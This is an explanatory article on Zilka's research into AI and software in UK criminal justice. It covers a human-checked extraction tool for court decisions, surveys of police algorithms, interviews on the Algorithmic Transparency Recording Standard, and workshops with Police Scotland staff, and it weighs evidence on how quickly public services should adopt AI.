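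In the murder cases, only five of the 260 answers that the user approved were wrong. One error came from a judge's remark that there had not been a lack of premeditation "such as to amount to a mitigating factor". The user took this to mean that the killing was unplanned, but the judge's position was more complicated.

The program was less good at finding all the relevant facts. With one suggestion per method, its average recall, the share of those facts it recovered, was 56% for the murder cases and 33% for the chats. Three suggestions raised recall to 78% and 75%, but more than doubled the time for the murder cases, to 227 seconds. A fully automatic system recovered 46% and 58%, and made far more mistakes. Leaving some answers unchecked to save 40% of the person's time reduced precision, the share of extracted answers that were correct, by about 20% and recall by about 10%.

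The people who did the checking also wrote the paper, so other users might be slower or less accurate. Missing facts could also mislead a study of bias. For example, if judges mention remorse more explicitly for some defendants than for others, a program that finds only the clearest statements could create a difference between groups or exaggerate a real one.

Automation has improved since then. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, to find the description of the crime in Slovak court decisions. Its output fully matched human labels in about 92% of cases, compared with 34.5% for a simple search for typical phrases. Copying out one passage is easier than inferring whether a killer planned the crime, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Current models are stronger than those either team used,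 and a researcher starting today might need a person to check only a sample of the answers.

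## What has her work with police shown, and what does she argue about AI in public services?

Risk scores like those in the Texas study are only a small part of the software that police, courts and prisons use. In 2022 nobody had a full list of the British tools, so Zilka, Holli Sargeant and Adrian Weller compiled a partial one from official websites, published reports, news articles, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers.

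### Software in British criminal justice

Zilka and colleagues sorted the tools into three categories. They left out several other technologies, including facial recognition and social media monitoring.

| Category | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | To record, store and search information | Niche RMS, a Canadian company's system in which several forces log and manage crimes |
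| Data analysis | To summarise past data without predicting anything | MapInfo, which West Midlands Police used to map where crimes had occurred |
| Risk prediction | To estimate future crime in a place or by a person | HART, which Durham police used to help decide whether to charge a suspect |

HART estimates how likely a suspect is to reoffend. Durham offered a four-month programme instead of prosecution to people HART rated as medium risk, and did not charge those who completed it.

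A map of past crime can have much the same effect as a prediction. If police send more patrols to a marked area, they will discover more offences there, and the area will look worse on the next map. The extra arrests can also raise residents' risk scores. The researchers therefore argued that agencies should consider how their tools affect one another as well as testing each one.

Much of the basic information about the tools was missing. The researchers knew that each tool had been in use at some point, but not always whether it still was. The Metropolitan Police kept a database of suspected gang members and gave each person a red, amber or green score for the harm they might cause or suffer. Amnesty International had reported that the scores were automatic, but the researchers found no further details of the method. Avon and Somerset Police said that staff were satisfied with its analytics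 tools, but it was unclear whether the force had checked if staff decisions had improved.

Forces had also tried and abandoned many tools, often without publishing the results, so another force could easily pay to repeat a failed trial. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police both dropped PredPol, an American program that predicts where crimes will occur.

Having a person make the final decision, as agencies often say they do, is a weak safeguard if that person cannot tell when the software's advice is wrong. In prisons, for example, a program suggests each prisoner's security category, and staff can change it. The suggestion depends on intelligence reports that are hard to verify or challenge. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, warned that biased intelligence about Muslim men and men from ethnic minorities could affect them throughout their time in prison. A pilot found no sign that the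 program increased the share of ethnic minority prisoners in the higher-risk categories, but the program did not reduce that share either.

Nobody was clearly responsible for finding such faults. Staff were supposed to question individual results, local managers were supposed to check that the tool was fair, and in some places a volunteer ethics committee was supposed to review it, but they often lacked the data, skills or time. Ethics committees also tended to see projects late, when a force had already spent so much that members might feel pressure to approve the project.

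In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a police force must satisfy itself that its software has no unacceptable racial or sex bias. But the Metropolitan Police told Parliament that some suppliers, citing commercial confidentiality, were reluctant to share enough information.

Zilka and her co-authors wanted a body to be clearly responsible for helping agencies choose or build tools and for ensuring that agencies test the tools before use. They also wanted agencies to publish the results unless security prevented it, and to let independent researchers examine the tools wherever possible.

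According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, the National Police Chiefs' Council said in 2023 that all UK police forces used data analytics and 15 used advanced forms of it. Most AI applications were for organisation and planning, such as sorting emergency calls by urgency. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) reports heavy reliance on private suppliers and growing interest in language models.

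Official guidance now addresses some of the survey's concerns. According to the College of Policing's *Governance* (2025), forces should not deploy AI without ethical scrutiny, and independent committees are best practice where the risk to people's rights is high. The College also wants forces to document the committee's advice and how it affected the decision. But the advice is not binding, and the chief constable makes the final decision.

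### A public record of police algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK government's format for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. A public body fills in a template with a short non-technical description followed by technical details, and the government publishes the record online. The 2022 draft was called the Algorithmic Transparency Standard.

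In February and March 2022, while the government was piloting the draft, Zilka, Marion Oswald and their co-authors interviewed 16 people online about what it would mean for policing. Ten represented police organisations and six represented commercial ones, including large consulting firms. The team published the findings in a report that year and in a conference paper in 2023.

Most interviewees saw some benefit in the standard. British police depend on public consent, and several interviewees thought openness would help the police earn it. Forces could learn from one another's tools and avoid paying for the same work twice. Filling in the template might also make staff think harder about a tool's drawbacks before using it.

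They also worried that people would judge a new tool without knowing how badly the existing method worked. One police interviewee said that an accuracy of 60% "doesn't sound very good at all". That could still be an improvement, but a reader would need to know the old method's accuracy to tell.

Another concern was that criminals might exploit the details. Kent Police, for instance, had a tool that used the answers to eight questions to estimate whether officers were likely to solve a minor assault or public order offence. A commercial interviewee said that someone who knew how this kind of tool worked could commit a crime while taking care over just a few pieces of evidence. The interviewee doubted this would happen in domestic abuse cases because emotions run too high.

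Some interviewees feared that the standard would strain resources, and one expected that partial information would alarm people and lead to more freedom of information requests. But a commercial interviewee said police forces should be answering the template's questions anyway. Suppliers might also resist publishing details that competitors could copy. Oswald and colleagues therefore recommended that police contracts require suppliers to disclose how a tool works, what data it uses and how well it performs.

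They also disagreed about when a force should publish. One officer thought early feedback on a short version could save a lot of work, while others did not want to publicise experiments that might change or fail. The researchers suggested a "Standard-Lite" for early projects. The government's next version of the standard encouraged teams to start the record early but expected them to publish it only when they piloted or deployed the tool. In response to the study and its own pilots, the government also added questions about performance and data quality, and gave clearer guidance on exemptions.

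Zilka and colleagues found no overriding reason to exempt the police from the standard, as long as it protected sensitive operations. They were more cautious about making it compulsory. Forces that saw no value in it might write as little as possible if the government required it too early, but only forces that were already open might take part if it stayed voluntary. The researchers thought compulsion could become reasonable in time, at least for high-risk or contentious uses such as facial recognition.

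The 16 interviewees do not represent the police as a whole. People who volunteer for a study of transparency may favour it more than their colleagues do. Few forces took part, and the sample may not reflect the views of chief officers.

The standard was voluntary in 2023 and probably still is for police. In governance guidance still online in June 2026, the College of Policing tells forces to publish documents "where appropriate" and does not mention the standard. This is weak evidence, though, because other police guidance may cover the standard. The published records do not cover the whole public sector. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, notes that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, has identified far more public sector algorithms than the records list.

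### What Police Scotland's staff wanted

The transparency interviews concerned a form that the government had already drafted. In the 2024 Police Scotland study, Zilka and her co-authors asked more broadly how the force should decide where, when and how to use data science. The research was participatory, meaning that the people who will use a system or be affected by it help decide what to build. The workshops with the force's staff took place in person and online.

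According to the University of Oxford, participants generally wanted the force to use more data science, but they thought its current uses needed a major overhaul. They found the existing tools unreliable and lacking in nuance. They were also wary of facial recognition and individual risk assessment, two of the uses that get the most attention outside the police.

They asked for simple, efficient tools and for training before anyone used them. They also wanted the force to document each tool's limitations and make sure staff knew about them. Data science teams should consult operational officers consistently, from the start.

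Many of their complaints were about organisational problems that better software would not fix. Leaders and operational staff had different goals. Participants said relying too heavily on metrics had made officers feel less free to use their judgement and had damaged public trust. They also feared that more data collection would add paperwork and discourage preventive work. Arrests, for example, are much easier to count than fights an officer prevented by knowing the people involved.

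These are the views of staff in one force, and they do not prove that the tools those staff preferred would work better. But they suggest that a force could get little from an accurate program if officers distrust the data or managers use the program to chase the wrong targets.

Both studies consulted people who work in or for the police, and the public may have different priorities. An officer may want a warning system that saves time, while someone it wrongly flags may care more about finding out and being able to appeal. A team that consults only officers could therefore make a tool easier to use without making it fairer. But the Scottish practitioners' doubts about facial recognition and risk scores show that officers do not always favour the most intrusive tools.

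Zilka and her co-authors acknowledged this gap in the transparency study. They called it critical to hear from people affected by police technology, expected these people's views to conflict with those of the police, and announced a project to start doing so. Among other things, they wanted to know whether the published records would help people to appeal or complain. In Zilka's October 2026 paper with Jorgensen, Reilly and others, a mixed group of stakeholders deliberates on the limits of acceptable risk in police AI.

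The University of Cambridge lists two other recent papers by Zilka and co-authors. A 2025 paper is about patterns of responsibility after AI causes harm. A 2026 paper is about how people and AI interact in missing persons investigations, where investigators have to make sense of information quickly.

### How fast should public services adopt AI?

In her Cambridge profile, Zilka writes that she is interested in how organisations can move beyond the hype, and in AI that "genuinely enables humans, not the other way around". ELICIT fits this description because it leaves the final answers to a person.

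Zilka wants evidence that AI helps public services, but she does not oppose its use. In their 2022 survey, she and her co-authors described greater efficiency and consistency as potential benefits that agencies still have to demonstrate. They asked for documents that state what each tool is for, how it will achieve this compared with the alternatives, and how the agency will monitor it. They also wanted clear accountability for these checks.

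Ministers and police leaders have a serious case for moving faster, because delays harm victims and leave defendants waiting for a verdict. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced the assistants and AI tools for judges to tackle record backlogs. The following month, senior officials discussed how to move from isolated pilots to lasting change across the system, according to Civil Service World's *Realising the opportunities of AI in justice, policing and security* (2026).

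The Metropolitan Police made a similar argument about crime, telling Parliament that if some technologies were off limits, criminals could still exploit them while the police could not use them to protect the public. In the transparency interviews, an officer said that current practice in domestic abuse cases had problems, and that failing to explore algorithms could expose victims to more harm. The Home Office rejected the claim that police were deploying technology without proper evaluation. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller replied that it was unclear what these evaluations were or who made sure they happened.

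The officer makes a good point about domestic abuse, but delaying a new tool does harm only if it works better than the old method, and the public can seldom check whether it does. In her July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in or near the UK justice system. Only seven had a public evaluation, and another was in progress. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation.

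Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, all of government tools. Academics carried out another three, and a supplier commissioned the last. The review mainly covers civil, family and administrative justice and includes only three criminal justice tools, so these figures are weak evidence about police software. Some agencies may also have evaluated their tools without publishing the results.

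Sargeant found no UK study of how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to triage or decide. Developers said that a person reviews the output of 17 of the 45 tools, but not of another ten, and it was unclear whether anyone reviews the output of the rest. No UK evaluation had tested whether human review works in practice. Zilka and her co-authors had doubted this safeguard in 2022.

In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls for a national centre to find out what works in public sector AI. The centre would resemble the body proposed in the 2022 survey but cover far more than criminal justice.

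Public services can test AI while they introduce it. Southwark Council and King's College London are among the partners in a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice, with results due in spring 2027. Citizens Advice and the government also ran a randomised trial of Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers. By the time of Sargeant's review, Citizens Advice and the government had published only selected results, although six local offices were already using Caddy and a national expansion was planned for 2026.
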